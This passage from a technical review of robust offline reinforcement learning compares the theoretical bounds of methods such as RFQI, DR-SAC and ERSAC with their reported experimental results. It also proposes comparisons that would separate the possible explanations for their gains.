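The bound is also far too large here. Without constants and logarithms, it is about 2,200 at 5,000 samples, although the chance of winning cannot exceed 1. The datasets were large even at 100 samples for each combination of balance and bet. With 676 combinations at each of 100 steps, that makes 6.8 million transitions, nearly seven times the size of the Hopper logs.

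The bound also doesn't predict how the gap grows with the number of possible balances. With the number of samples per combination fixed, the bound should depend on the number of balances only through a logarithm, but Shi and Chi found that the gap grew linearly when they varied the number of balances from 25 to 250. This doesn't violate the bound, which lies far above all the measured gaps. In larger games, the gambler also has more bets to choose from and needs to win more money in the same 100 steps, so the task may have become harder to learn.

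The program must also have used a much smaller constant in the pessimism penalty than the proof requires. Even with a constant of 1, the penalty for a bet with 100 samples would be above 100, and every estimated value would drop to zero.

In the same paper's perturbation test, the learner got 1,000 samples per combination and a radius of 0.01 or 0.2, then played 3,000 games with each of several coins whose chance of heads ranged from 25% to 75%. The best ordinary policy for the original coin won most often when the coin had changed little, but did much worse than the robust policies once the chance of heads fell below about 50%.

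This test matches the theory far better than the robot tests do. A KL set of radius 0.2 contains every coin in the tested range with at least a 29% chance of heads, so nearly all the altered games were inside the ambiguity set. The adversary can also choose a different coin for every bet, but this does not change the best robust value. More money is always better for the gambler, so the worst coin is always the one least likely to show heads. The worst-case return is therefore the return with that one coin, which a perturbation test can measure. On a walking robot, by contrast, extra mass may help in one posture and hurt in another.

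### Tests that vary the amount of data

For robots, the most direct check of the theorems would be to shorten the log and measure how much performance drops under altered physics. Neither Panaganti and colleagues nor Cui and colleagues varied the log size within a task. Qiao and colleagues cut one log to a tenth of its size, which increased the losses from altered physics, but two sizes are too few to establish the rate at which these losses grow as the log shrinks.

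Chenreddy and Delage varied both the amount of data and the policy that collected it, but they tested the learned policies on unaltered systems. They trained risk-seeking, risk-averse and risk-neutral policies to collect the data, and had each one act randomly 10% of the time. The table shows scores averaged over these three data-collection policies, for ERSAC with a box-shaped set of Q-values and with an ellipsoid that covers 90% of the samples. A score of 100 matches the risk-neutral data-collection policy.

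| Transitions | CartPole, box | CartPole, ellipsoid | LunarLander, box | LunarLander, ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 76 | 79 | 69 | 97 |
| 10,000 | 96 | 100 | 93 | 101 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 104 |

If the shortfall fell as one over the square root of the sample size, ten times the data would reduce it by a factor of about 3.2. The box's shortfall on CartPole would then go from 24 to about 8 and then to 2 or 3, but it went from 24 to 4 to 0. Faster improvement is consistent with an upper bound. It can also be expected when actions are discrete, because the policy is already optimal once the errors in the Q-values are smaller than the gap between the best action and the next best.

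The recording policy mattered less than the amount of data. With the ellipsoid, average scores differed by at most 4 points between the three recording policies, both on these tasks and on two small decision problems. Every log included random actions, which may have kept coverage from becoming very poor. It is unknown whether the recording policy would matter as little on an altered robot.

### What else could explain RFQI's gains

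RFQI and FQI learn from the same log and both use batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), so neither the log nor BCQ can explain the difference in their results by itself, though either may determine whether a difference appears. Apart from luck in choosing the radius, the main possible explanations are a shorter effective horizon and errors in the dual network that act as a penalty on risky steps.

Running FQI on Hopper with a discount factor of 0.495 can separate these two explanations, because it tests the shorter horizon without a dual network. The simulator is deterministic, so RFQI with a perfect dual network would have exactly the same targets as this version of FQI. If FQI then did as well as RFQI on the altered robots, the shorter horizon would be enough to explain the result. If RFQI were still clearly ahead, the likely cause would be fitting errors in its dual network, because the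 two algorithms would otherwise be nearly the same. The published comparison used a discount factor of 0.99 for both.

A result from Cui and colleagues suggests that the horizon is not the whole explanation. They ran RFQI on CartPole with a radius of 0.75, and it reached the maximum return on the unaltered task. With perfect caps, its discount factor would have been about 0.25. Dropping the pole after 20 steps would then lower the discounted return by only about a trillionth of a step's reward, too little for any regression to detect. The useful signal must have come from elsewhere, such as the dual network's errors or BCQ's tendency to copy the logged actions.

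Cui and colleagues also found that fitting the dual function less thoroughly lowered RFQI's score on the unaltered LunarLander from 201 to about 176. Repeating this comparison with weaker engines would show whether a better fit makes the policy more robust or less. If the policy's robustness comes from fitting errors, its advantage over FQI should shrink as the fit improves.

### DR-SAC without randomness

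DR-SAC's results need a different explanation, because a KL adversary cannot add new outcomes. In a deterministic simulator, where the current state and action fix the next state, the adversary can change nothing, so the exact robust update is the same as SAC's. HalfCheetah and Reacher, which run on MuJoCo, and Pendulum are all deterministic, so the theory predicts no gain over SAC on these three tasks.

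The gains must therefore come from the approximations, or from chance. DR-SAC's variational autoencoder generates several next states even where only one is possible, and the adversary gives more weight to the worst of them. If the values of the generated states are roughly Gaussian, the worst case is √(2ρ) standard deviations below their mean, or 0.63 at ρ = 0.2. In effect, DR-SAC penalizes actions after which a small error in predicting the next state would greatly change that state's value. This could well help on a heavier robot, which also ends each step in a slightly different state. But the size of the penalty depends on how inaccurate the autoencoder is, and a perfect autoencoder would remove the penalty.

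This would explain why the results depended on how many random numbers the autoencoder used to represent a next state. It also means that DR-SAC differs from SAC in two ways, because it uses worst-case values and learns from generated next states instead of logged ones. Running DR-SAC with a radius of zero would separate the two effects, because it would still use generated states but take their average value.

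### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

DR-SAC builds on SAC and RFQI builds on BCQ, so their results may differ because of the base algorithm as well as the robust target. Testing each robust target with both base algorithms would show how much of the difference comes from the target.

| Possible cause | Comparison on altered robots | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter horizon | RFQI against FQI with discount factor γ(1 − ρ) | equal performance |
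| Errors in the dual network | RFQI with dual networks of different accuracy | less advantage with a better fit |
| Generated next states | DR-SAC with its usual radius and with zero | equal performance, both better than SAC |
| Base algorithm | each robust target in both BCQ and SAC | the ranking follows the base algorithm |
| Dataset | the same algorithms on logs of different size and randomness | an advantage only on some logs |
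| Choice of radius | choose it on some physical changes, test on others | less advantage on the new changes |

Each comparison needs several training runs with different random seeds, since chance could decide the result if there were only one. The first takes little enough computing time that almost anyone could try it. At the training speeds Cui and colleagues measured on Reacher, five runs of FQI at the lower discount factor would take a little over an hour, and five runs of RFQI for comparison would take about 13 hours.
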